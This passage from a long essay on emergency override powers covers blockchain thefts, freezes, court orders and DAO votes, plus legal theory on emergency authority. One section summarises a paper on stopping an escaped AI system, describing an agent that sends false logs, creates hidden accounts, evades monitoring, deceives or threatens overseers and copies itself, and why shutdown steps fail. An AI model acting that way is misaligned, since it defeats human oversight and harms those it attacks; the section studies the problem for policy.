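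The losses could follow another curve that also produces a few very large values. Elem and Talmon's advice to design emergency powers for rare disasters holds despite this mistake, because it depends only on how concentrated the losses are. But nobody should use the fitted curve to predict how often a theft larger than any in the data will occur.

### Putting a price on each arrangement

To compare emergency powers, Elem and Talmon use this formula:

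**Expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over all possible events, of probability × (time × damage rate + disruption)**

The standing cost is what a system loses because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. Time is how long it takes to stop the problem, and the damage rate is the money lost per minute until then. Disruption is the harm the intervention causes everyone else.

Suppose a system faces one kind of attack, which has a 5% chance of happening each year. An attack costs $1 million a minute, and stopping it causes $2 million of disruption. These figures and the standing costs below are invented.

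| Who can intervene | Standing cost | Time | Calculation (in millions) | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | $5 million | 30 minutes | 5 + 0.05 × (30 + 2) | $6.6 million |
| A council | $1 million | 75 minutes | 1 + 0.05 × (75 + 2) | $4.85 million |
| A vote | None | 3 days | 0 + 0.05 × (200 + 2) | $10.1 million |

Three days contain 4,320 minutes, so the original formula would give $4.32 billion in damage for the last row. The calculation assumes that the thief can steal at most $200 million.

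The council is the cheapest choice here because it avoids most of the users' distrust and gives up only 45 minutes of response time. If the yearly risk of an attack is above about 8.9%, key holders become cheaper because their faster response makes up for the extra $4 million in standing cost. Below about 0.8%, attacks are so rare that a vote is cheapest.

A project can also combine these arrangements. The core team of Liqwid, a lending application, can halt its markets with one signature if price data fails. This takes 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group can pause the markets but needs four signatures. Limiting the single key to one kind of emergency may keep the ongoing risk of having it low.

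### What the formula leaves out

The example depends heavily on the standing cost, which nobody can observe directly. If it were $3 million for key holders instead of $5 million, they would be a better choice than the council. Elem and Talmon suggest estimating it from the system's market value, a discount for the emergency power and a measure of community sentiment, but the discount is a guess. They accept that such variables are more useful as aids to thinking than as precise estimates.

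The formula also assumes that interventions always work, but a thief may find a way around a freeze, as happened on Sonic. Damage also rarely accumulates at a constant rate. The Binance thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, so neither a 30-minute nor a 75-minute response would have stopped the withdrawals. Later freezes helped only because some of the coins had an issuer or were on a network with a council.

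Elem and Talmon count the disruption from a pause once, however long it lasts, arguing that a three-hour pause isn't three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. That may be true, but someone who can't repay a loan or sell a falling asset is usually worse off after three hours than after one. They suggest estimating the disruption from one minute of the system's trading volume, which seems far too low for a pause that lasts all day.

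An attacker can also exploit an emergency power. In October 2024 thieves stole $50 million from the lending application Radiant Capital by compromising the devices of people who could sign its transactions. Radiant's council paused the application on three blockchains about two hours after the attack began, and removing the compromised signers took several more hours. A designer could include this risk in the standing cost or add it as another event, but the formula doesn't help estimate it.

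The formula also leaves out negotiation, which sometimes matters more than any emergency power. In 2023 a thief took $197 million from Euler, another lending application, and returned it after negotiations.

The formula does not establish whether a power is legitimate, because it adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them or whether they agreed to the arrangement. A company that secretly kept a master key might have the lowest expected cost, because users can't distrust a power they don't know about. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that legitimacy also depends on how people use a power and what they do with it afterward, and they give StakeWise as one example.

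### StakeWise's vote on giving up its power

StakeWise lets people earn income on coins they deposit and gives them tradable tokens, osETH and osGNO, in exchange. In November 2025 the thief who exploited the flaw in Balancer's pools took some of these tokens. StakeWise's emergency group of seven signers, only one of which was its core team, used a special role in the token contracts to destroy the tokens in the thief's wallet and create the same number at an address controlled by StakeWise's DAO. This recovered $20.7 million without pausing anything for other users.

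The signers had shown that they could delete the tokens in anyone's wallet. That power could worry any token holder, even though few users would object to its use against a thief. After the recovery, the team asked the DAO to vote on giving up the power.

This went further than Arbitrum's council, which left one decision about the money to the DAO but kept the power to seize more. StakeWise's token holders also had to choose whether to give up the power permanently, which would protect them from corrupt or hacked signers but leave the victims of the next theft without the remedy that had just worked. Elem and Talmon recommend a middle course for councils in general, in which their powers lapse unless token holders regularly renew them.

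## Courts and governments

StakeWise's token holders could decide what to do with their signers' power, but people outside a system have no vote in it, even when an override determines whether they get their money back. This is the main argument for leaving overrides to public authority. A court has to hear anyone with a legal claim, even if they never used the system. It also has to choose between rival claims, explain its choice and allow an appeal. In a democracy, voters can change the law it applies.

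The argument supports formal orders much more than informal requests. Circle and Tether, for example, froze the Binance thieves' coins partly at the US government's request. An official who makes such a request does not have to publish reasons, and the owner of a frozen wallet has no ruling to appeal.

### Two sets of victims and one sum of money

On May 1, 2026, ten days after Arbitrum's council announced its seizure of the Kelp thief's ether, Charlie Gerstein posted a legal notice in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the DAO's forum thread about releasing the money. Gerstein represents people who hold unpaid US court judgments against North Korea. According to DL News, his clients include Han Kim and Yong Kim, relatives of a South Korean pastor whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. The awards listed in the notice total about $877 million before interest, some 12 times the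 value of the ether.

Outside observers had blamed the Kelp theft on the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. The creditors reasoned that the ether was therefore North Korean property, which they could collect.

New York law lets a creditor send a restraining notice to anyone who holds a debtor's property. The recipient may not transfer the property for up to a year and can be punished for contempt of court for disobeying. The creditor only has to state in the notice that the debtor has an interest in the property, so the Kims did not first have to prove who had robbed Kelp. A federal court had authorized Gerstein to serve the notice but had not ruled on who owned the ether. To discourage careless notices, the law makes creditors liable to the true owner for any damage the restraint causes.

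The notice also covers any North Korean property that reaches the DAO later. If the council seizes money from the same hackers again, the victims of that theft will face the creditors' claim from the start.

Aave LLC, which helps develop Aave, asked the court on May 4 to lift the restraint. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) quotes its central argument, that "a thief does not own what he steals". The company also dismissed the evidence against North Korea as "internet-post hearsay opinions", as yyctrader reports in *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. It wanted the creditors to post a bond of at least $300 million if the restraint stayed. According to Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), the creditors answered that the ether should stay frozen so they could collect. Law360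 puts their judgments at $696 million, less than the total of the awards in the notice.

Aave's argument is sound for an ordinary theft, but the attackers had not simply taken the ether. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the London law firm Travers Smith, explains that they used a forged message to obtain unbacked rsETH. They then deposited it as collateral and borrowed about $236 million in real ether from Aave and other lenders, whose programs made the loans as they were written to do. In many legal systems, a thief gets no ownership of stolen property, but someone who obtains property by fraud may own it until the victim cancels the deal. Aave could still win if the court called this fraud, but it would need a better argument.

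### Why partnership frightens voters

ForkLog reports that the court papers classified Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership. In US law, people who run a business together for profit can become partners without signing anything or intending to. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts, so if ARB holders were partners, someone with $50 of tokens could in principle owe millions of dollars.

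Voting would add to a holder's legal risk, because anyone who read the notice and then voted to release the ether could face a contempt charge. Delegates who vote under their own names would be the easiest to find. Treating the DAO as a partnership gives creditors someone to sue, but it could also leave the DAO's decisions to people who are anonymous or have little to lose.

The creditors had cited lawsuits against two other organizations, Lido DAO and bZx DAO, as proof that courts regard DAOs as partnerships. Aave's lawyers called this "flatly false". In both cases the judge had let the partnership argument go forward at an early stage without finally deciding it. The rulings therefore don't prove the creditors' claim, though voters still have reason to worry that a court could treat them as partners.

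Judge Margaret Garnett removed the immediate danger on May 8. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that she allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC and protected the voters and whoever started the transaction, but left everything else undecided. Aave LLC agreed to obey the restraint as if the creditors had served the notice on it directly, so their claim still applied to the ether at its new address.

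This was practical because a judge can hold a company to account much more easily than a crowd of token holders. The DAO kept its voting procedure, but its vote could no longer release the ether and could only determine who held it while the court decided who owned it.

Aave also wanted a fast ruling, warning that falling prices could force sales of borrowers' collateral and add to the losses. According to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026), Garnett found on May 13 that Aave had not shown this harm was actual and imminent. Garnett set a hearing for June 5 and asked both sides to answer six sets of questions first. The questions included whether the difference between theft and fraud mattered, which law determined who got paid first, whether to treat the ether as held in trust for the victims, and whether Aave or Arbitrum could identify those victims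 and pay each a proportional share.

Neither a council of engineers nor a vote of token holders is well suited to questions like these. The DAO's voters had overwhelmingly backed repaying the Kelp victims and had no particular reason to consider the Kims. A judge might well reject the Kims' claim too, but would hear it first. Going through the court also meant a delay for Kelp's and Aave's users, whom nobody had accused of anything.

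The case also supports a warning from defenders of fixed rules that a known power to move coins attracts people who want to use it. The same group of creditors had already pursued the companies that issue digital dollars. A February 2026 filing (Docket Alarm, 2026) concerns which assets issued by Circle and Tether the companies must hand over to satisfy judgments against North Korea and Iran. If a company can freeze or reissue coins for a theft victim, it can do the same for a creditor, and a court can order it to.

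### The Abu Dhabi freezing order

After the October 2026 theft, Binance went to the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own legal system. By November 19 it had obtained a worldwide order freezing up to $6.5 billion in assets linked to the alleged thieves. Binance's law firm, Gibson Dunn, called it potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*). Binance said it had traced about 26,000 wallet addresses. *Domstol fryser miljarder efter historiens största kryptokupp* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the order affects 18 crypto companies that nobody accuses of a crime.

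The court's powers are broad. HSF Kramer's *ADGM Courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders* describes an earlier case in which the claimant relied on a regulation that allows an injunction whenever one appears "just and convenient".

A freezing order binds people but can't stop a transfer on a blockchain, so a thief who holds the private keys can ignore it. The order works through companies with offices and licenses, which risk penalties if they help move the coins it lists. Stolen bitcoin in the thief's own wallet stays out of reach until someone tries to sell it through such a company. Seizure rules have the same limit. Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2026) describes draft rules in South Korea that would require debtors to transfer seized coins to a court officer. This would work only if the debtor cooperates or somebody else has the keys.

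The order also came about three weeks after the theft, whereas Tether and Circle had frozen coins within the hour. Its main benefit is putting a judge in charge of a process that private companies had begun on request. Some of the 26,000 addresses on the list are likely to belong to innocent people, as happened with the first freezes. Those owners can now ask a court to correct the mistake, though a lawyer in Abu Dhabi may cost more than a small balance is worth.

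### Whether a court can make someone override

The orders in New York and Abu Dhabi barred people from moving money. A court can also order someone to use a power they would rather not use, as the High Court in London did in 2023.

An attacker stole $320 million from the Wormhole bridge, and some of the money ended up in Oasis, an application developed by the company Oazo Apps. As Travers Smith recounts, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained a court order a year later requiring Oazo to exploit a known flaw in its own smart contracts and move the stolen assets without the attacker's key. Oazo had apparently never meant to have that ability. The order was effective because the court could compel Oazo and Oazo could still change its software.

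The case is unreported and the public did not get the judge's reasons, so other operators cannot easily learn what the judge considered. Published reasons are one of the main advantages a court has over a council.

In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, a company that said it had lost access to a large amount of bitcoin argued that Bitcoin's developers controlled the software and therefore owed a duty of care, or even of loyalty, to owners whose coins were stolen or inaccessible. In 2023 the Court of Appeal decided only that the claim was serious enough to go to trial. Travers Smith, which worked on the case, writes that whether someone owes such a duty depends on how much control they have over the software.

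Tulip's claim never reached a full trial. In a separate case in 2024, the High Court found that Craig Wright, the man behind Tulip, had lied about inventing Bitcoin and forged documents to support the lie. If developers had owed a duty to everyone who reported lost keys, they would have had to judge Wright's story themselves, with no power to question witnesses.

A general duty to act is therefore much harder to justify than an order like the one in Oasis. Oazo carried out a single transfer after a judge had considered the claim. Under a general duty, developers would have to decide for themselves whom to help, and the losing side could sue them.

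Although it seems fair not to blame people for failing to do what they cannot do, a duty based on control also gives developers a reason to give up control. They could avoid liability by deleting the emergency switch, even if users would be safer with it.

Arbitrum's council seized funds twice in 2026, so it can no longer say that it lacks control. Travers Smith expects that courts may order people who help govern such a network to return assets, and notes that calling the organization a DAO will not settle whether they have legal duties. It also warns that if investigators trace stolen coins to the wrong address, the innocent owner may have a case against both the person who received the money and those who moved it.

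### US legislation on who counts as in control

The Clarity Act, the main US bill on digital assets, would establish that developers who never hold customers' money are not money transmitters. Gibson Dunn reports that the Senate text released in July 2026 kept this safe harbor, Section 10604. Much of the industry supports it, while some law enforcement groups warn that it could weaken protection against illicit finance.

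This protection fits emergency councils badly. Nine members of Arbitrum's council can move anyone's coins, which a programmer who publishes wallet software cannot do. Although they do not hold the money from day to day, it is hard to call their power non-custodial after they have used it to empty a wallet. Even if the safe harbor covered them, an exemption from the rules for money transmitters would not determine when they may seize funds or protect them from claims by the wallet's owner.

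The Senate had scheduled a vote for September. Akin's *CryptoLink Newsletter July 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that negotiations remained unresolved after the August recess, with disputes over ethics, consumer protection, illicit finance, market integrity and payments to holders of digital dollars. It does not list emergency councils among the disputes.

### Six steps for stopping an escaped AI system

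Officials may need to stop an AI system before they can consider who should be compensated. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), found that if the US government concluded that a system had escaped the control of its deployer, the company using it, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. Cutting the power is the last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly.

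| Step | Who would act | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
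| 4. Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its internet connection | Network companies and the data center's landlord | One missed connection is enough to keep it online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut it off from the power grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

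Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case well short of a catastrophe, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

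The first step fails because the agent sends the firm false logs. It also creates new passwords under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The company that built the original model cannot help either, because its license gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

More generally, they expect the early steps to fail for four reasons. The developer may be unwilling to act, unable to act, or compromised by the system itself, or people may disagree for too long about whether they have lost control. These should not be treated as independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. To use invented figures, if each had a 10% chance of happening and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases. If the system caused them all, the combined chance could approach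 10%.

Colgan and colleagues report signs in tests that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection, and it works equally well when the government causes the outage.

If the companies involved will not act, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route. A judge could order a data center operator that refuses at step 4 to comply. Getting an order takes time, and officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model needs far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, less visible and more numerous than training sites.

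How much the delay matters depends on the crisis. In the hospital example, an order that took several days could still prevent weeks of harm. Such an order would have been useless on April 1, 2026, when thieves took $285 million in twelve minutes from Drift, a trading application on the Solana blockchain. Colgan and colleagues also accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. Courts can therefore help with an agent that runs in one fixed place, but probably not with a self-sovereign agent that keeps copying itself.

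Some critics say current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This is true of much of the debate over authority. An official whose right to give the order is accepted by everyone may still have no way to enforce it.

### What the law in Europe and California requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. A deployer with reason to think such a system presents a serious risk must suspend its use, and national regulators can order it off the market. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until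 as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring, so the stop button requirement may come too late for the systems now in use.

For general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most AI agents, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded.

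California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law gives no official the power to switch a model off. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down the copies of their models under their control.

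Both laws depend on officials being able to find a responsible company. The European duties fall mainly on the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, and California's fall on whoever trained the model. An agent that rents its own processors may, in practice, have no deployer. The person who launched it may be anonymous or dead, and the company that trained its model may not know the agent exists. The people renting out the processors are easier to find, but neither law clearly makes them responsible for the agent.

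The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. In 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury's sanctions power did not cover the service's unchangeable smart contracts, because nobody could own or control them and they were therefore not property. Officials faced with an ownerless agent would have to use their general powers over the people who supply its computing, data and money, and get a separate order for each supplier they could find.

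## Can approval afterwards make an unauthorised override legitimate?

People who override a system without a mandate often ask for approval once the danger has passed. Whether this approval can make up for the missing mandate is the first question on which the five views of authority clearly disagree. Someone who thinks authority belongs to the community can accept a late vote if enough users agree. A defender of fixed rules would reject the vote, because users had no right to set the rules aside even before the override. Operators who stopped an immediate danger would say they already had permission and needed a vote only for what came next. Supporters of councils want to settle the mandate before the crisis. A court may undo an override even if most users like it.

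Lawyers have argued about the same problem in states for much longer, and writers on blockchains have borrowed their theories.

### Schmitt, Kelsen and The DAO

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that a rule can get its authority only from another rule. A parking fine is valid because a statute allows it, and the statute is valid because lawmakers followed the constitution. The chain ends in what Kelsen called the basic norm, an assumption that people ought to follow the constitution. Every law depends on this assumption, though no law contains it. Nobody's personal will has authority in such a system, so an official who acts without a rule that authorises it has no more right to do so than anyone else.

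Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, thought emergencies proved this wrong. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). Lawmakers write rules for normal conditions, so someone has to decide whether conditions are normal and what to do if they aren't. Schmitt argued that this person is really in charge, regardless of the constitution.

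*Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) compares blockchains to Kelsen's legal order. A validator checks only whether a transaction follows the protocol, not who is paying whom or why. In this comparison, the basic norm is that people ought to follow the protocol.

They find that the crisis over The DAO resembled Schmitt's account. A single attacker ended normal conditions, and no existing procedure could restore them. Developers in effect declared an emergency when they worked out in a private channel how to get exchanges to stop trading. The hard fork then created a new order. But Ethereum had no rules like those in many constitutions on who can declare an emergency and for how long, and no equivalent of the presidents and judges who apply such rules in states.

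Ethereum's developers and its Foundation decided that there was an emergency, but they had to abandon their first remedy, the freeze, and could not stop dissenters from keeping the old chain alive. Reijers and colleagues therefore overstate the power of the developers and the Foundation when they conclude that both were already acting as the sovereign before the fork.

Schmitt's theory also covers only who has the power to decide, which does not establish who is entitled to decide. Reijers and colleagues use the theory to challenge rule-based systems but do not endorse it. Kelsen's theory can show that an act was valid, but not that the rules behind it were fair.

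Kelsen allowed for something like later approval. He thought that if a revolution succeeds and people start obeying the new government, they have adopted a new basic norm, and the new government's laws are valid. The revolution remains illegal under the old constitution. By this reasoning, the 2016 refund is valid on Ethereum but a breach of the rules on Ethereum Classic, and there is no higher rule for deciding which chain is right.

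### The Roman dictatorship

The Romans avoided the need for later approval by controlling how a dictator was appointed and how long he served. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate asked the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator. Neither consul could appoint himself. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil lawsuits or start an offensive war. He had to step down within six months, and his term could not be renewed.

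Ackerman writes that Rome named about ninety dictators over three hundred years and that none of them broke the time limit. But Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without a time limit, so the limit held only while powerful men respected it.

Elem and Talmon call this kind of power commissarial, because its holder is commissioned only to restore the old order. Someone who uses an emergency to set up a new order exceeds that commission. Most people who have overridden a blockchain without a mandate fail the first requirement of the Roman standard, because they chose themselves.

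### Breaking the rule and admitting it

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Oren Gross argues that a government that claims never to bend its laws will break them anyway in a severe crisis, and then deny it. If it writes exceptions into the law instead, they tend to outlast the crisis. Gross would keep the law as it is and accept that officials will sometimes break it. They must then admit openly what they did and let the public decide whether to punish or excuse them.

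One of his examples is George Little, a US Navy captain during an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing from them as well, and Little captured a Danish vessel, the *Flying Fish*, on its way from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress repaid him in 1807, which excused him without changing the rule he had broken.

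Gross also cites Thomas Jefferson, who compared such an official to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorized deal for a child. When the child grows up, the guardian can explain the deal but cannot demand approval. If the child rejects it, Jefferson has the guardian say, "I must get out of the scrape as I can."

Under this proposal, the official remains liable if the public never decides. Gross expects the risk of liability to discourage people from breaking the law except in extreme danger. Victims may still be able to claim compensation even if the public votes to excuse the official.

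The deterrent works only if the official could have to pay personally. Gross acknowledges that the US government now covers such costs for its employees almost automatically. Binance's offer to pay the legal costs of Arbitrum's council would weaken the deterrent in the same way.

Gross also concedes that his proposal sets no limit on what a public may approve. Ackerman fears that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue will stir up panic and keep their powers permanently. This objection is serious for a country with an army but weaker for a blockchain whose users can leave.

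### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's own plan is mainly about how long emergency powers should last. A president or prime minister could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. The powers would then lapse unless a simple majority approved them for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

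Under these rules, a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency. Leaders who will soon need their opponents' votes have a reason to use the powers carefully, but also to hide abuses. Ackerman would therefore give opposition members a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish a report.

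South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which later extensions need 60% of the National Assembly. When Ackerman was writing, the ruling party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. A 70% threshold would have required votes from other parties.

Ackerman's plan relies on the legislature being too divided to keep reaching the higher voting thresholds. Those thresholds offer much less protection in a token-weighted vote, where a single holder may be able to reach 80% alone.

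### How Steem's witnesses froze Justin Sun's stake

Steem is a blockchain built for Steemit, a blogging site that pays writers in tokens. Holders who lock up their tokens can vote for the 20 main witnesses, who produce most of the blocks. In 2020 each holder could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and each vote carried the full weight of the holder's tokens. A group with slightly more tokens than its rivals could therefore win all 20 seats. Seventeen witnesses could change the blockchain's rules.

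Steemit Inc, the company behind the site, had mined a large number of tokens before outsiders had a fair chance to compete. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts this stake at 30% of the supply, while other accounts put it closer to 20%. The company had said for years that it would spend the tokens on developing Steem and would not vote with them, but nobody had written that promise into the software.

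On February 14, 2020, Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, founder of another blockchain, Tron. Many witnesses feared that Sun would use the company's stake to replace them and then change the rules against users' wishes. At 10 p.m. UTC on February 23, a majority of the witnesses adopted software that blocked the company's accounts, according to *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020).

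The witnesses' joint announcement, *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, lists five accounts and 12 blocked operations, including voting, transferring tokens and offering them for sale. It describes the freeze as temporary and reversible but gives no end date. In *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta*, one witness promised to keep the freeze at least until Sun put his intentions in writing. Another announcement, *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Soft Fork 0.22.2 released + Steem-in-a-box update*, called for Sun to prove that he would not use the stake maliciously, which is hard to do because it concerns future conduct.

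Some users objected in comments on the joint statement. One pointed out that locked tokens took 13 weeks to release, so the witnesses could have blocked only Sun's votes and still had weeks to respond if he began to withdraw. A supporter of the freeze replied that if Sun moved even the first week's tokens to a new account, they would carry enormous influence. Others accused the witnesses of protecting their own paid positions. Commenters counted one or two of the top 20 witnesses who had not installed the new software.

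### How exchanges voted the witnesses out

Sun's side retaliated on March 2. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million tokens so they could vote. Steemit's team used their support to replace all 20 witnesses with its own and lift the freeze.

The exchanges were voting with their customers' deposits. Under Steem's rules nobody could withdraw the locked tokens for 13 weeks, so Steemit's team planned an emergency update to cut the wait to between one and three days. The team called the witnesses' freeze "criminal and illegal" and promised to hand governance back to the community after four to six weeks.

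Changpeng Zhao of Binance said he had approved the vote in advance, thinking it was for a regular upgrade. Vitalik Buterin said it was apparently the first big case of a "de facto bribe attack" on coin voting. He described the bribe as the convenience that exchanges offer their customers, which also leaves the exchanges holding the customers' votes.

Angry users lobbied Binance and Huobi on Twitter, and both exchanges had withdrawn their votes by the early hours of March 3, according to *The Steem News @ 3 March 2020* (2020). The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that both denied taking bribes, and that Steemit's lead blockchain developer and head of communications resigned. Sun told followers that Steem had "defeated the hackers", according to ForkLog's *Justin Sun May Lose Battle for Steemit as Exchanges Flee the Battlefield*.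 About 18 witnesses met Sun but reached no lasting agreement. The two sides eventually split the 20 seats, and neither had the 17 needed to change the rules.

### The founding of Hive

The witnesses' side then left to start its own blockchain, Hive. *The Steem News @ 17 March 2020* (2020) lists its founders as former top witnesses, more than 30 developers and several leading applications. They planned the split for 10 a.m. Eastern time on March 20, according to The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020).

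Hive copied Steem's history and gave holders one new coin for each Steem token, but it gave nothing for Steemit's stake or to accounts that had actively backed Sun's side. The Block's *Binance, Huobi to support Steem hard fork into Hive* (2020) reports that the two exchanges, which had helped remove the witnesses, agreed to support the new chain. They had good reason to cooperate, because the founders had warned in *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* that if an exchange took part in an emergency hard fork before the split, its customers would get no Hive coins.

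Each group in the dispute claimed authority on a different basis:

| Group | Claim to authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The elected witnesses | Token holders had chosen them, and the company had promised not to vote with its stake | They disabled the votes of the holder most likely to remove them |
| Sun and Steemit's team | They had bought the tokens, and Steem's rules gave every locked token a vote | They ignored the company's promise and needed other people's tokens to win |
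| The exchanges | They held the keys to the tokens | Their customers had not agreed to the vote |
| Hive's founders | Anyone may copy the software, and nobody had to join | They decided who would receive coins |

Schmitt's test is little help in choosing among them. The witnesses decided on the exception on February 23, and Sun and the exchanges did so on March 2, so the sovereign changed in just over a week. Kelsen's test does not help much either, because Steem's software allowed witnesses to ignore transactions and exchanges to vote with tokens they held, and it did not include the company's promise.

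The witnesses had invited later approval by telling users who disagreed, in their statement, to vote for someone else. But they had already blocked the votes of the largest holder who disagreed. On March 2 a majority of the votes cast went against them. Their supporters could fairly dismiss that result, because exchanges had voted on their customers' behalf without permission. Neither the witnesses' original election nor their removal shows what Steem's users as a whole thought of the freeze.

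Hive is better evidence of what some Steem users wanted, because developers and writers had to choose to move their work there. The number of people holding Hive coins would be weak evidence, since they received the coins automatically. On March 19 Buterin wrote that if Hive overtook Steem, it would show that the community "is in charge and cannot be bought". According to ForkLog, Sun replied that he was watching whether Ethereum Classic would overtake Ethereum. Both treated size as the test, though people often join the larger chain because they expect others to.

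Buterin's 2021 essay *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* uses Steem and Hive to argue that ownership of a coin depends on whether a community accepts it. Hive's founders could act on that idea without taking anything from Sun, who kept his tokens on Steem. Someone who considers the February freeze a theft can therefore still accept the March departure, and joining Hive did not necessarily mean approving of the freeze.

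### Solend's two votes

Solend is a lending application on the Solana blockchain. In June 2022 one user had deposited about 5.7 million SOL, Solana's coin, and borrowed $108 million in digital dollars against it. If the coin's price fell to $22.30, Solend's software would let outsiders repay up to a fifth of the loan, about $21 million, and take some of the collateral at a discount. Solend's team feared the outsiders would sell the coins all at once on Solana's small exchanges, push the price down further and leave other depositors with losses. The team could not get the user to reduce the loan.

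On June 19 the team asked holders of Solend's token for temporary power over the user's account, so that it could sell the collateral privately if the price fell that far. Voting lasted only a few hours. The proposal passed with 97.5% in favor, but a single wallet cast about 1 million of the 1.15 million yes votes. Those who voted held little more than 1% of all the tokens.

The plan caused an outcry because Solend had promised lending without anyone in charge. On June 20, before anyone had used the emergency power, a second vote canceled the first by 99.8% to 0.2%. It also extended future voting periods to a day and required the team to find a solution that didn't involve taking over an account. A later vote capped loans at $50 million per account, and the user moved some of the debt to another lender.

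On Solend the approval came before the override, and many users still did not accept it as legitimate. A prior vote is clearly not enough if one wallet can decide it. The team argued that it had to protect other depositors, but the danger had not yet arrived, so it had time to hold a longer vote and explain the alternatives.

The second vote was not much more representative. Voters cast about 1.48 million tokens in favour and only a few thousand against, so the large wallet either changed its position or did not vote. The reversal is still easier to accept than the original decision, because it gave the user back the protection of rules everyone had joined under, and giving up a power over someone's property should take less consent than acquiring one.

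### Who votes, and what they know

Later approval means most when the voters include the people who bear the consequences. Token votes often fall short. Curry's *Limitations of Trust and Legitimacy in Blockchain* cites a 2022 study of ten popular DAOs in which less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting tokens. Another study found turnout below 2% in nearly half of DAOs.

Ackerman's thresholds would not have helped on Solend, where the largest wallet cast more than 80% of the votes in the first ballot. The 90.9% vote on Sui would also have met his highest threshold, although validators were mostly voting with other people's coins. A project could cap how much any one holder, exchange or validator contributes to a majority. Large holders could get around this by spreading their tokens over many wallets, so a cap would work best where voters are known by name.

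The person whose property is at stake should also have a vote, or at least a chance to object before the result is final. Steem's witnesses denied Sun the vote while offering to negotiate. If they were right that the company had promised never to vote with the stake, they had a case for blocking its votes on witnesses, but a much weaker one for preventing sales, which the promise did not cover.

Voters also need to know what they are approving. The witnesses did fairly well on this by publishing the accounts, the blocked operations and the code. Binance did badly. If Zhao thought he was supporting a regular upgrade, he did not knowingly consent to removing 20 elected witnesses, and Binance's customers had even less information than he did. Ackerman's remedy suggests giving known critics access to the evidence and private messages behind an override before the vote. A team may have to withhold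 details that would help an attacker, but it should not decide alone which details those are.

### Whether the power ends

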